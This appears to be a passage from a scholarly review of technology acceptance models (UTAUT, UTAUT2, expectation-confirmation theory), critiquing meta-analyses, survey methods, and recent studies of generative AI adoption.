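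UTAUT2 does better mainly because of habit. With all its predictors in the model, habit has a coefficient of 0.40 on intention and performance expectancy has 0.31, while the coefficients for social influence and facilitating conditions fall to almost zero. Habit also predicts use more strongly than intention does (0.37 versus 0.20). By contrast, Tamilmani, Rana and Dwivedi (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Evaluation of UTAUT2*, pooled 60 studies and found that the path from intention to use was the strongest in the model. The two results may be compatible, because a path's strength depends on which other predictors are present. Habit's effect on use has also been studied less than intention's, with only 24 of Blut and colleagues' samples measuring it.

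### Putting attitude back

Dwivedi and colleagues disagreed with the decision to drop attitude. They thought UTAUT described the technology and its setting but left out the individual, and they put attitude between its four beliefs and intention. Their model explained seven percentage points more of the variance in intention than UTAUT did, and six points more in use.

Most of the gain for use came from a direct path from attitude to use that the researchers hadn't planned. They had expected attitude to affect use through intention, but they added the direct path because their fit statistics pointed to it and earlier studies of TAM had found one too. With that path in place, attitude had a coefficient of 0.37 on use, and intention's fell from 0.34 to 0.12. Only 19 studies related attitude to use, which is a small number to support such a large change. The path also needs testing on new data,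 because a path added to fit one set of data will tend to fit that set well.

Newer tests of the revised model haven't been very demanding. Sadiq and colleagues reviewed 36 studies that applied it, most often to mobile payments, and found that attitude was a consistently strong predictor of both intention and use. But only two of the studies covered more than one country, and many surveyed people just once. Someone who likes a payment app and uses it daily may like it because she uses it, and a single survey can't show which came first.

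### The 2022 revision

Blut and colleagues considered dozens of additions to UTAUT2 and kept the four that explained most: compatibility (how well a technology fits the user's life and ways of doing things), education, cost, and personal innovativeness (readiness to try new technology). Compatibility is the most important of these, and Venkatesh and colleagues had already included it in facilitating conditions in 2003.

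The revised theory explains 74 percent of the variance in intention and 47 percent in use, but its results support little of UTAUT. Performance expectancy's coefficient on intention drops to 0.06, compared with 0.62 for compatibility and 0.59 for habit. Intention's coefficient on use turns negative, at −0.17. Taken literally, this means that among people who have the same habits and find a technology equally compatible, those with stronger intentions to use it will use it less.

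The negative weight for intention is hard to believe, and it comes from the correlations among the predictors. In the pooled data, intention correlates 0.66 with both habit and compatibility, but those two correlate only 0.21 with each other. Because they overlap so little, together they account for 72 percent of the variance in intention. Their own correlations with use (0.56 and 0.44) then imply that intention should correlate about 0.55 with use, even if it had no effect of its own. The actual correlation is 0.50, so intention's weight is negative, at −0.16 in a model with only these three predictors.

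These results all depend on the correlation of 0.21 between compatibility and habit. That seems low, because compatibility correlates 0.70 with performance expectancy, which correlates 0.45 with habit. If compatibility and habit also correlated 0.45, intention's weight would be about +0.11. The weight changes sign when their correlation is roughly 0.32.

Researchers risk errors of this sort whenever they build a model from average correlations, because each average comes from a different set of studies. One may describe students using a learning app and the next may describe bank customers. Some pairs of variables are also measured together in only a few studies. Although 737,112 people contributed data overall, Blut and colleagues set the sample size for their models at 1,665. This is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that small samples pull down heavily. The negative path is therefore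 probably an artefact, and the 74 percent figure is somewhat doubtful too, since it depends on the same low correlation. The finding that habit rivals intention as a predictor of use is more reliable because it appeared before compatibility was added to the model.

### How the surveys inflate the correlations

According to *Predicting Behavioral Intention or Actual Usage of Technology?* (2024), most studies of acceptance ask people how much they use a system instead of consulting records. A meta-analysis of these studies can average out random error, but not an error that most of them share.

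How researchers measure use affects the results. Wu and Du's *Toward a better understanding of behavioral intention and system usage constructs* (2012) compared actual usage, reported usage (roughly, how much people say they use a system) and assessed usage (roughly, how people rate themselves as users). Intention correlated most strongly with assessed usage and least with actual usage. Wu and Du also found that beliefs such as usefulness correlate much more strongly with intention than with use, and concluded that intention is not a good substitute for use. Similarly, a 2010 review of TAM studies by Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues found that usefulness and ease of use were less likely than intention to correlate with actual use.

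Beliefs predict self-rated use well partly because both are measured in the same questionnaire. Some people tick high numbers for almost everything, and others are in a bad mood that day, which affects their answers on both. Suppose the true correlation between usefulness and use is 0.30, and such tendencies account for a fifth of the variance in each score. The tendencies add 0.20 to the correlation and the real link contributes 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the measured correlation will be 0.44. Correcting for unreliability inflates it further. A person who always ticks high numbers is consistent, so her rating style counts as reliable measurement, and the correction enlarges its effect as well as that of the real link.

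A separate problem arises when a survey measures intention and use at the same time. If a nurse reports on one form how often she has used a records system and whether she intends to use it, her current intention can't have caused that past use, though the past use may well have shaped her intention. A correlation from such a survey doesn't test UTAUT's prediction, which is about use in the following weeks or months. *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, a meta-analysis and critical review, notes that some studies find an effect of intention on use and others don't, and attributes the disagreement partly to differences in design like these.

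The wording of the questions can also produce correlations. David Gefen and Kai Larsen showed this for TAM in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research* (2017). They used software that estimates how close words are in meaning from how often they occur in the same texts, and ran it on newspaper articles unrelated to technology acceptance. They could reconstruct much of TAM from those word patterns alone. "Useful", "easy" and "intend to use" go together in ordinary English, so answers to questions containing them will tend to correlate too. Real survey answers fitted TAM significantly better than the newspaper data did, which means that respondents were adding information of their own. Gefen and Larsen proposed keeping the model and controlling for the closeness of the wording.

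Intention still predicted use when use was logged, with a coefficient of about 0.6 in the 2003 study. Logs also have faults. If they miss what people do on a second device, for instance, they can make a prediction look less accurate than it was. Wu and Du recommend measuring both actual and assessed usage in every study. This is better than choosing one, because the gap between their correlations with intention gives some idea of how much the questionnaire contributes.

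### The case against the whole approach

In 2007, the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems* published two essays that questioned whether this line of research was worth continuing. Both were mainly about TAM, but most of their objections also applied to UTAUT.

Richard Bagozzi's *The Legacy of the Technology Acceptance Model and a Proposal for a Paradigm Shift* criticized the step from intention to use, which he thought researchers accepted far too readily. The models leave out what happens between deciding to use a system and using it, when a person has to make plans, get past obstacles and sometimes reconsider. He also argued that a theory that ends with use stops too early, because people use technology to achieve something else. He considered UTAUT a collection of predictors in need of a theory, and counted 41 for intention and at least eight for use, including the interaction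 terms.

In *Quo vadis TAM?*, Izak Benbasat and Henri Barki were more concerned with the questions that the research had displaced. Hundreds of studies had confirmed that people prefer useful systems, but few had examined what makes a system useful. They thought the steady stream of small extensions to TAM gave an illusion of progress. They also wanted a concept of use that covered more than how much people use a system.

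Later data support Bagozzi's doubts about intention fairly well. Intention correlates with use at 0.50, only slightly more than performance expectancy does (0.46), although in UTAUT performance expectancy affects use through intention. Benbasat and Barki's complaint is harder to test with correlations, but the 2022 revision does little to answer it, because knowing that people use technology that fits their lives helps a designer only slightly more than knowing that they use technology they find useful.

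### The defence: few researchers have tested the full model

Blut and colleagues describe a 2016 review in which Venkatesh, Thong and Xu repeated their 2012 complaint that most studies left out UTAUT's moderators and so never tested the whole theory. The reviewers still saw plenty of room to develop the theory by adding predictors and by studying more closely how a model's results depend on the country, organisation or technology. Dwivedi and colleagues, who are less attached to the moderators, also found that few studies had used all four. They point out that the omission is sometimes unavoidable. If a firm requires everyone to use a system, voluntariness doesn't vary and can't moderate anything.

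Incomplete testing is a fair defence of UTAUT against the claim that the evidence has refuted it, but it equally undermines the claim that thousands of studies have confirmed it. Blut and colleagues accept this and suggest that incomplete tests may have made UTAUT look more robust than it is. Bagozzi's complaint about the number of predictors also weakens the defence, because a full test needs enough employees in each of 24 groups, so most studies will test only part of the theory.

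Blut and colleagues could test the moderators only indirectly. UTAUT predicts that performance expectancy matters more to men and to younger workers. But across the 907 samples, its link with intention was no weaker where the average user was older or more of the users were women. This is a crude test, because a sample with an average age of 35 may contain people of 20 and 60 who respond quite differently. They left out voluntariness because most studies don't report it. They also expected UTAUT's predictors to be weaker among employees than among consumers, but found hardly any difference.

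Differences between countries and technologies were easier to find. For example, social influence had a stronger link with intention in collectivist cultures and for mobile technologies. Blut and colleagues conclude that no single set of predictors suits every setting, and that researchers should expect each predictor's weight to change. That is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If performance expectancy turns out not to matter in some study, the theory's defenders can say that the context was different, unless they specified beforehand in which contexts it would not matter.

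Privacy software is a good test of UTAUT's predictions because its benefits are hard to see. A tracker blocker doesn't speed up a user's work, and the user never sees the tracking it prevents. In *Cultural Differences in the Adoption of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Raman, Abdalla Mikhaeil and colleagues (2024) note that few people adopt such tools and that users may not fully understand the benefits. They chose UTAUT2 to look for what might encourage adoption in different countries. Venkatesh and the same three co-authors titled a later paper on these technologies *The Sky is Falling, UTAUT Has Failed!* If UTAUT did fail for privacy software, that would limit the theory's scope but would be weak evidence about office software, where people can usually tell whether a program helps them.

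UTAUT's defenders and critics largely agree on two points. Blut and colleagues observe that most of the studies they collected did not look beyond intention and use, and they ask for research on how technology affects its users, including their health and happiness. They also say that few studies collect data over time, although researchers keep recommending it. They leave open whether the later stages of use need a different version of UTAUT.

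## What UTAUT studies of AI tools have found

In *Adoption and Use of AI Tools*, which appeared online in 2021, before ChatGPT, UTAUT's lead author, Viswanath Venkatesh, proposes a plan for research. The paper reports no new data. Venkatesh lists reasons why employees might not take up AI tools and suggests where each might fit in the model. He limits the plan to tools that advise an employee who still makes the decision.

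### Six obstacles and where they fit in the model

Four of the general obstacles come from the AI model itself. Users often can't see how it reaches an answer, which is hard to accept when they are accountable for the result. It makes mistakes, and people may trust and use it less as these build up. A model that learns over time tends to make more of its mistakes early on. A model may also have biases that nobody notices at first. Venkatesh's example is Amazon's tool for screening job applications, which was biased against women.

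The other two come from employees. They may trust their own judgment or a coworker's more than the tool's, even when their own biases are worse. Some don't want an algorithm involved, however accurate it is. Venkatesh adds four obstacles specific to operations management, mostly involving missing data and changing conditions in supply chains.

Suppose an accountant's new forecasting tool sometimes gets a figure badly wrong. In Venkatesh's scheme, the errors may be a cause of one of UTAUT's four beliefs, lowering her performance expectancy and so her intention to use the tool. Her comfort with uncertainty might act as a moderator, reducing the effect of her doubts on that intention. Errors could also be a new predictor, lowering her intention directly even though she still thinks the tool helps her on balance.

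A survey could tell these possibilities apart. If errors affect intention to use a tool only through performance expectancy, two accountants who find the tool equally helpful should have the same intention to use it, however many errors each has seen. But the agenda contains no prediction about which possibility is correct, so almost any finding about errors would fit it.

Employees discover many of these problems only by using a tool, as errors add up, performance improves or a bias comes to light. UTAUT has no path from use back to belief, and the agenda's four research directions (causes of the beliefs, moderators, new predictors and consequences) don't include one.

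Venkatesh nevertheless writes that researchers have used UTAUT to study the "full spectrum" from initial adoption to post-adoptive use. He cites a 2011 study, on which he was lead author, that added UTAUT's predictors to an existing two-stage model of continued use. This is evidence that UTAUT's predictors are useful for studying continued use, but weaker evidence that UTAUT can explain it on its own.

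### Developers, the public and language learners

Most research on generative AI has used UTAUT more simply, by giving its survey statements to a new group of people. Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, surveyed 154 software developers at small and medium-sized Italian companies. They asked once whether the developers intended to keep using generative AI, and used five of UTAUT2's seven beliefs to predict the answers. The model explained 65 percent of the variance. Performance expectancy was the strongest predictor, enjoyment also mattered, and ease of use had a smaller effect. Social influence and facilitating conditions had no significant effect.

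Calefato and colleagues conclude that continued use depends on individual experience, whereas social and organisational support matters more for adoption. But their main survey didn't include people who hadn't yet adopted the tools, so this comparison relies on other researchers' results. A simpler explanation for the missing effect of social influence is that the developers were free to choose whether to use the tools. Among voluntary users in the 2003 study, other people's wishes had hardly any effect on intention, even right after training.

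A six-month pilot at one of these companies, Apuliasoft, came closer to following people over time. In the first survey, all 22 developers who had used generative AI thought it could speed up development. In the second, 16 of 17 said that it had, while 71 percent saw at least a slight improvement in quality and 18 percent saw a slight decline. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each person's answers across the two. Only 17 people answered the second survey, down from 27 in the first. If developers who had lost interest were more likely to skip the second survey, its results are too favorable.

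In the pilot, 15 of the 17 developers used the tools daily or several times a week, yet their average habit score was 2.98 out of 5, just below the midpoint. They may have decided each time whether a task was worth a prompt. The researchers dropped habit from the main survey, so the survey can't show how much habit contributes to continued use.

Matthes, Reinhardt and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,990 members of the general public in Austria, Denmark, France and Serbia in September 2024 for *Predicting the Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence for Health Information*. This too was a single survey, and the outcome was the intention to use generative AI for health questions. UTAUT2, extended with health literacy and health status, explained 79 to 86 percent of the variance in intention, depending on the country. Performance expectancy was the strongest predictor in all four countries.

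Those percentages are far above the 44 percent that UTAUT2 explained without interactions in 2012. One reason is that the researchers used a method that removes random measurement error when estimating the links between beliefs. Another is that 60 percent of respondents had never used generative AI for health questions. Matthes and colleagues warn that their habit scale may largely separate users from non-users, because someone who has never asked a chatbot about their health can hardly agree that they do so automatically.

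An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 40 percent of people have tried a tool and average 5 on intention, while the rest average 3, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.2. Whether someone has tried the tool would then alone explain 40 percent of the variance in intention, without any measure of beliefs.

Studies of students and other learners have produced lower figures. In *Psychological determinants of GenAI adoption for foreign language education*, an extended UTAUT2 explained 45 percent of the variance in intention to use generative AI and 38 percent of the variance in use. Social influence, performance expectancy and effort expectancy raised intention, while anxiety and habit lowered it.

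The table compares these three studies with the averages from *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies published in 2026. The figures are coefficients on intention, and a dash means the source gives no result.

| Predictor | Italian developers | Public in four countries | Language learners | Average in higher education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Strongest | 0.44 to 0.53 | Positive | 0.33 |
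| Effort expectancy | Small, positive | No clear effect | Positive | 0.21 |
| Social influence | No clear effect | No clear effect | Positive | 0.21 |
| Facilitating conditions | No clear effect | 0.12 to 0.24 | – | – |
| Enjoyment | Positive | 0.22 to 0.45 | No clear effect | – |
| Habit | Left out | 0.28 to 0.32 | Negative | – |

### Where the results agree and conflict

Performance expectancy is the only predictor with a positive effect in every column. Each average in the meta-analysis uses only 11 to 20 of the 119 eligible studies. *A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects, 0.32 for usefulness and 0.18 for ease of use, and no sign that they had changed between 2019 and 2024.

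Even this result varies a lot between groups. *Faculty Acceptance of Generative AI in Higher Education* (Alotaibi, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.26 between usefulness and intention among university teachers, which means usefulness accounts for about 7 percent of the variance in intention. The average for all technologies in Blut and colleagues' data was 0.64, after correction for unreliable scales.

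*Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* also gives prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of a new study is likely to fall. For four of the six relationships it pooled, the interval included zero, so a university can't rely on the average to predict whether ease of use or colleagues' opinions will affect its own students. Part of the variation is regional. The coefficient for effort expectancy was 0.09 in Chinese samples and 0.29 elsewhere, while social influence had a stronger effect in China (0.25 against 0.17).

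Findings on effort expectancy may conflict partly because researchers define effort differently. Matthes and colleagues asked whether learning to use generative AI seemed easy. Anyone who can type a question into a search engine will probably say yes, so the answers may not help much in predicting who intends to use it. Calefato and colleagues define effort more broadly, to include writing good prompts and interpreting the output. In their interviews, 11 developers worried about unreliable results, and many said they double-checked the output. The researchers classified this worry under effort expectancy, whereas Venkatesh had linked errors mainly to performance expectancy. Both choices make sense, since wrong answers make a tool less useful and checking for them takes work, but as a result different studies can count the same fault against different beliefs.

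"Habit" also refers to different things in these studies. Matthes and colleagues measured the habit of using generative AI itself, as UTAUT2 does. The language study describes the habits that lowered intention as existing learning habits. A student who is used to flashcards and a grammar book may see little need for a chatbot. That result doesn't contradict UTAUT2, because it concerns the habit of studying in other ways.

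Other studies may appear to disagree even though they found the same effect. Elinzano and Ching (2024), in *Determinants of ChatGPT Adoption in Academe & Other Fields*, reviewed 53 studies and noted which predictors were statistically significant. Results differed even within one country. In Bangladesh, ease of use was significant in one study of students but not in another. Significance depends on sample size as well as on the strength of an effect. A correlation of 0.10 will usually fall below the standard threshold for significance in a survey of 200 people but easily exceed it in a survey of 1,000.

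The same review found that habit was usually not significant. The studies date from ChatGPT's first year or two, when many people would have had little time to form a habit.

### Trust, anxiety and other additions

Researchers have often added variables to UTAUT, arguing that AI differs from earlier office software. In Elinzano and Ching's review, trust, personal innovativeness and self-efficacy were the additions most often found significant. Blut and colleagues had also kept personal innovativeness in their revision of UTAUT for technology in general.

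To find out how much a new variable improves prediction, a researcher has to fit the model with and without it and compare the variance explained. A significant coefficient doesn't show this. Trust may add little, because people who trust a tool's answers will generally also expect it to help them. Matthes and colleagues make this argument to defend leaving trust and perceived risk out of their model, though they recommend testing both in future. The two variables they did add, health literacy and health status, had almost no effect.

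The case for adding anxiety is somewhat stronger. UTAUT left it out in 2003 because it seemed to work through effort expectancy, which makes sense if people are nervous about operating a computer. Wolfe, Price and colleagues argue in *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025) that people's fears about AI are different. An employee may find a chat assistant easy to use and still worry that it will replace her or that she will lose control over her work. If so, anxiety should lower intention even among people who find the tool easy, and it did in the language study, whose model also included effort expectancy. But the 45 percent that model explains is no more than the original UTAUT beliefs explain in Blut and colleagues' data, so adding anxiety may refine the explanation without improving predictions much.

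Privacy concern may also explain some of the variance in adoption. *The influence of privacy concern on AI adoption* (Thompson and Mullins, 2025) found a correlation of −0.32 between the two in a pooled sample of 644. On its own, this would account for about 10 percent of the variance. Some of that may overlap with what UTAUT already measures, since people who worry about privacy may also expect less from the tool.

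### Differences between groups of employees

Wolfe and colleagues surveyed 2,257 employees of one multinational consulting firm to see whether seniority, professional experience and region were related to the use of AI. Seniority made some difference, with 70 percent of directors using AI tools in their work compared with 50 percent of consultants. Experience and region made no clear difference. Among the 1,256 employees who used AI, all the groups used it about equally often.

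The users also rated UTAUT's four beliefs, their intention, and three variables that UTAUT had left out (attitude, self-efficacy and anxiety). The groups differed only slightly, and group membership accounted for at most about 4 percent of the variation in any score. Anxiety varied with seniority and experience, but the researchers didn't test which groups differed from one another.

These results provide little evidence about UTAUT's moderators, because Wolfe and colleagues compared the groups' average scores, not how strongly each belief affected intention. Two groups can have the same average performance expectancy even if it strongly affects intention in one and has no effect in the other. Wolfe and colleagues also defined experience as years in a profession, while UTAUT defines it as time since training on the system, so a consultant with 20 years in the profession may have started using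 AI only last month.

The correlation between performance expectancy and intention was 0.30, well below the average in Blut and colleagues' meta-analysis, partly because the intention scale had a reliability of only 0.63. Blut and colleagues' correction for unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.42, which is still somewhat low. The choice of respondents may explain some of the remaining gap. The 1,001 employees who didn't use AI never answered the questions about the beliefs in UTAUT, and they probably included many who thought AI wouldn't help them. Leaving out people with low scores narrows the range of both beliefs and intentions, which tends to weaken the correlation.

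### What "intention to adopt" means to someone who already uses the tool

Wolfe and colleagues left out non-users because they thought people without direct experience had no basis for judging how useful or easy to use a tool is. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of users' attitudes, but it departs from the original purpose of acceptance models, which was to predict whether people would take up a system they hadn't yet used in their work.

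Ayyoub (2025) used UTAUT to study what affects educators' intention to use generative AI in higher education. An educator who has used a chatbot every week for a year has already adopted it, so if she strongly agrees that she intends to use it, she means that she plans to continue. She now rates its usefulness from experience, and her use may have produced that rating instead of resulting from it.

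A survey of users can also be misleading about why they adopted a tool. For example, managers at a firm might urge 100 employees to try an AI assistant and say nothing about it to another 100.

| | Employees | Tried the assistant | Plan to continue | Share of users who plan to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager urged them | 100 | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Manager said nothing | 100 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

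Urging made employees four times as likely to try the assistant. But a researcher who surveys only the 100 users will find no relation between urging and their intentions, and may advise the firm that managers' encouragement doesn't matter. Calefato and colleagues avoid this mistake in their wording by calling their outcome continued-use intention. They found that social influence had no effect on it, but social influence could still have greatly affected who tried the tools.

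When a sample includes both users and non-users, a question about intention measures whether users plan to continue and whether non-users plan to start. In Matthes and colleagues' survey, 40 percent of respondents had already used generative AI for health questions. A single coefficient for performance expectancy averages the two decisions, so it could hide a belief that matters a great deal for one and very little for the other.

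Reviews show that researchers have seldom measured anything beyond intention. *Voluntary Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education and TVET* (Ramli, Hashim and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 studies of students, 18 of which used UTAUT or UTAUT2. Eleven measured only intention, 12 measured intention and use, and none measured continuance as an outcome. Most surveyed students once and relied on self-reports. The review doesn't report how many of the studies surveyed existing users. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader set of 243 studies of attitudes to generative AI, where intention was the most common outcome and few studies followed people over time.

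When studies do measure use, intention often seems to predict it very well. *Understanding ChatGPT adoption among medical students* reports a coefficient of 0.777 and a model that explains 60 percent of the variance in use. The square of that coefficient is 0.604, so intention evidently accounts for all of the explained variance. But the students reported their own use, so the result is open to the same doubts as other self-reports. The average coefficient in *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* was 0.52, close to the average correlation for earlier technologies.

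The beliefs UTAUT measures also predict users' intention to continue, as they did among the Italian developers. But those predictions don't explain why other users have stopped. A survey of current users would miss a developer who gave up a coding assistant after two months, along with his reasons for leaving.

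## How satisfaction forms after first use

Internet providers and online banks in the 1990s needed to keep their customers, but some left soon after signing up. Acceptance models do little to explain why. If a customer signs up because she thinks online banking is useful, that belief should keep her using it, so if she leaves, something must have changed after she started. In *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001), the information systems researcher Anol Bhattacherjee called this the acceptance-discontinuance anomaly and proposed the expectation-confirmation model (ECM) as a first explanation.

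Bhattacherjee had worked on the problem before. In *Understanding post-adoption behavior in the context of online services*, Parthasarathy and Bhattacherjee (1998) developed 11 hypotheses about why people dropped an online service and how they differed from those who kept it. Bhattacherjee also drew on a study by the firm Inteco, which Vedadi and Warkentin (2016) describe in *Continuance Intention on Using Mobile Banking Applications*. In that study, people who cancelled their service mostly blamed slow access, busy phone lines, poor help lines and other technical trouble. Customers generally discover these problems only after signing up.

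### From buying again to using again

The ECM is based on a marketing theory, Richard Oliver's expectation-confirmation theory of 1980, which explains why consumers buy a product again. As Laugesen (2012) sets out in *The Role of Confirmation in IS Continuance Theory*, a consumer forms an expectation before buying, uses the product, judges how well it performs and compares that judgment with the expectation. The comparison affects her satisfaction, which affects whether she buys again. A printer that lasts three years will please someone who expected two and annoy someone who expected five.

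Researchers call a better-than-expected result *positive disconfirmation* and a worse-than-expected one *negative disconfirmation*, but they use these terms loosely. Laugesen found that studies of "confirmation" and studies of "disconfirmation" used virtually the same questions.

Bhattacherjee thought continuing to use a system was much like buying a product again. Both decisions follow an earlier one, depend on what first use was like, and can reverse the earlier decision. He made two changes to Oliver's theory. He left out the expectation before use and the judgment of performance, arguing that confirmation and satisfaction already reflect them, so he could test the model with a single survey of existing users. He then added perceived usefulness, measured after use, as an up-to-date expectation. After six months with a system, what a person expects from it next month depends more on those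 six months than on what she believed beforehand.

### The five paths

The ECM has four variables, and three equations connect them:

usefulness = a × confirmation

satisfaction = b₁ × confirmation + b₂ × usefulness

continuance intention = c₁ × satisfaction + c₂ × usefulness

Confirmation affects perceived usefulness because people revise their beliefs based on experience. A customer who finds that online banking saves her more trips to the branch than she expected will consider it more useful. UTAUT has no path from experience back to belief.

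*Confirmation to satisfaction.* This is Oliver's original idea. Getting at least what one expected is pleasant, and getting less is disappointing.

*Usefulness to satisfaction.* People also tend to be more satisfied with a system they find useful, whatever they had expected of it. This is the weakest of the model's five paths, and Bhattacherjee dropped it from a later version he published with Chieh-Peng Lin in 2014.

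Bhattacherjee expected satisfaction to be the main influence on continuance intention. Satisfaction has no role before adoption because people have not yet used the system. Once they have, he argued, they trust their own experience more than their guesses about future benefits. Satisfaction is a feeling about past use, so including it also brings back something close to the attitude that UTAUT had left out.

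The path from usefulness to continuance intention comes from TAM. It covers people who keep using a system because they expect it to be useful, even if they have not enjoyed it so far. An accountant may hate her firm's reporting software and still plan to use it at year-end because nothing else will produce the accounts.

### The bank survey and its replications

Bhattacherjee tested the model on customers of one bank who already banked online. He sent a paper questionnaire with the monthly statements of 1,000 randomly chosen customers, and 122 replied. The data supported all five paths, and the model explained 41 percent of the variance in continuance intention. The coefficient of usefulness on satisfaction was 0.227.

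The response rate was 12 percent, so the 122 respondents may have been unusually keen or annoyed. The survey also could not test the anomaly directly, because all of the respondents were still customers.

Vedadi and Warkentin repeated the study in 2015 with business students who used mobile banking apps from several American banks. They too found support for all five paths, and their model explained 67 percent of the variance in continuance intention. They also published the correlations among their four scales, so readers can calculate the coefficients.

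| Path | Coefficient, from the 2015 correlations |
|---|---|
| Confirmation to usefulness | 0.59 |
| Confirmation to satisfaction | 0.61 |
| Usefulness to satisfaction | 0.25 |
| Satisfaction to continuance intention | 0.43 |
| Usefulness to continuance intention | 0.49 |

Their text gives 0.607 for the path from confirmation to usefulness, but the correlations produce exactly that figure for confirmation to satisfaction, so they probably mislabelled it. The 0.525 they quote from the 2001 study for the same path may also be mislabelled.

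In these data, usefulness has a slightly larger coefficient on intention than satisfaction does, contrary to what Bhattacherjee expected. The data closely fit the ECM's assumption that confirmation affects intention only through satisfaction and usefulness. Under that assumption, the coefficients in the table imply a correlation of 0.61 between confirmation and intention, and the actual correlation was 0.62. UTAUT did worse on a similar check in Blut and colleagues' data.

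The 67 percent is probably too high, however. Of the 396 students who responded, Vedadi and Warkentin sensibly removed 42 who failed an attention check and 27 who answered in a fixed pattern. They then removed another 71 as statistical outliers, more than a fifth of those remaining. Such outliers have unusual combinations of answers. A student might, for example, be unhappy with her app but firmly intend to keep using it. Excluding these people tends to make the model fit better. The students had also used mobile banking for three years on average, so they had to compare their experience with expectations from long before.

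Two earlier replications had more mixed results. In *The Expectance-Confirmation Model of IS Continuance*, Sørebø, Andreassen and Karlsson (2005) surveyed online banking customers in Scandinavia. Usefulness seemed to be the key influence on customers' intention to continue, and the study could not confirm any effect of satisfaction. *A Replication of the Post-Acceptance Model in the Context of E-Learning* reports nearly the reverse for users of an e-learning system, with confirmation and satisfaction mattering while usefulness did not stand out. FORRT's *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only Vedadi and Warkentin's study and records it as a success, so it makes the model seem more consistently supported than it is.

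The two mixed results may be due to chance rather than real differences between banking and e-learning. Satisfaction and usefulness overlap a good deal (their correlation in the 2015 data was 0.61), and when two predictors overlap, one of them can easily appear to account for most of their combined effect in a modest sample.

Laugesen pooled 75 studies from 2001 to 2012, and the results support the model's general shape. After correction for unreliable scales, confirmation had an average correlation of 0.64 with satisfaction, 0.59 with usefulness and 0.60 with continuance intention. The correlations varied widely, and for satisfaction the interval meant to cover 95 percent of settings ran from 0.19 to 1. The correlation between confirmation and continuance intention was 0.72 for educational systems, 0.59 for personal ones and 0.48 for corporate ones. Laugesen's explanation for the low corporate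 figure is that many employees have to keep using a system whether or not it met their expectations.

*Re-examining post-acceptance model of information systems continuance* (2023), a newer meta-analysis of 214 studies with 84,343 people, found that all the paths in the original model were statistically significant, though even weak paths would be in a sample that large. The relationships it added to the model are more informative. Enjoyment and trust both increased satisfaction and continuance, and enjoyment had the larger effect. Satisfaction also improved people's attitude to the technology, which in turn affected their intention to keep using it.

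### Two users with different expectations

Suppose two analysts are about to get an AI assistant. On a seven-point scale for usefulness, the first expects to rate it 6 and the second expects to rate it 4. After two months, both rate it 5.

UTAUT predicts that the first analyst will be keener to start. In the first 2003 study, a one-point difference in performance expectancy just after training was associated with a 0.59-point difference in intention. If the two analysts are otherwise alike, the first should therefore score about 1.2 points higher on intention.

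After two months, the first analyst has got one point less than she expected, and the second one point more. The ECM predicts that the second will be more satisfied and, since the two now find the assistant equally useful, that she will also have the stronger intention to keep using it.

The ECM makes no prediction about adoption, but its prediction for the second month differs from UTAUT's. UTAUT uses only current beliefs, and since the two analysts now have the same beliefs, it predicts the same intention for both. In the ECM, what they expected before first use still affects their intention. To find out which model is right, researchers need to know what people expected before they used the system, which a single survey of existing users can't reliably measure.

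### How beliefs change between two surveys

In 2004, Bhattacherjee and Premkumar set out to explain why beliefs about a system's usefulness and attitudes towards using it change over time. They surveyed students before and after the students had used new software, which was a computer-based training system in one study and a tool for building applications quickly in the other.

Their explanation adds two things that can arise only through use, disconfirmation and satisfaction. Disconfirmation changes the belief about usefulness, and satisfaction changes the attitude. For usefulness, the idea comes down to an equation of this kind:

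later usefulness = a₁ × earlier usefulness + a₂ × disconfirmation

If a₂ is positive, students who found the software better than expected rated it higher afterwards than their first rating alone would predict. The equation controls for earlier usefulness ratings, so a student who was enthusiastic all along doesn't count as evidence that disconfirmation changed her mind. This comes much closer to testing change than the 2001 survey did.

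The results supported the model for both kinds of software, with some differences between them. The students' comments agreed with some of the statistical findings. Bhattacherjee and Premkumar concluded that models of technology use over time should include disconfirmation and satisfaction, neither of which appears in UTAUT, published a year earlier.

The measure of disconfirmation is a weak point in this evidence. *Expectation confirmation* (Brown, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2008) lists the study among those that asked people directly how their experience compared with their expectations. Someone who now loves the software is likely to answer that it exceeded her expectations, even if she has forgotten what they were. Her answer then partly restates her current opinion, so we should expect the two to be correlated.

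### Adding UTAUT's beliefs to the continuance model

Usefulness is the only belief about the system in the ECM. But a customer might leave an online service because it became awkward to use, or because nobody answered the help line, while still believing it would be useful if it worked. *Extending the two-stage information systems continuance model* (2011), by Venkatesh and co-authors, addressed this by putting all four UTAUT beliefs into one model of continuance. Venkatesh later cited the study as evidence of UTAUT's reach.

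The continuance model already included usefulness, which corresponds to UTAUT's performance expectancy, and UTAUT added effort expectancy, social influence and facilitating conditions. Bhattacherjee and Premkumar contributed the two stages, before and after use, with disconfirmation and satisfaction to explain what changes between them. Venkatesh and his co-authors added trust because they were studying government websites where people send sensitive personal information. A taxpayer may find online filing quick and easy but still go back to paper if she stops trusting the site with her income details.

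A longitudinal study of 3,159 Hong Kong citizens tested the expanded model on two technologies for using government services online. The results supported the model "in general", though its explanation of how beliefs change came entirely from the continuance model.

The beliefs in UTAUT can also help explain satisfaction when adoption is mandatory. In *Modeling Citizen Satisfaction with Mandatory Adoption of an E-Government Technology*, Chan, Thong and colleagues surveyed 1,179 Hong Kong citizens before and after they received a compulsory smart card for government services. Intention to adopt means little when everyone must have the card, so the researchers made satisfaction the outcome and found that the usual adoption beliefs predicted it.

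### Why subtracting expectation from experience misleads

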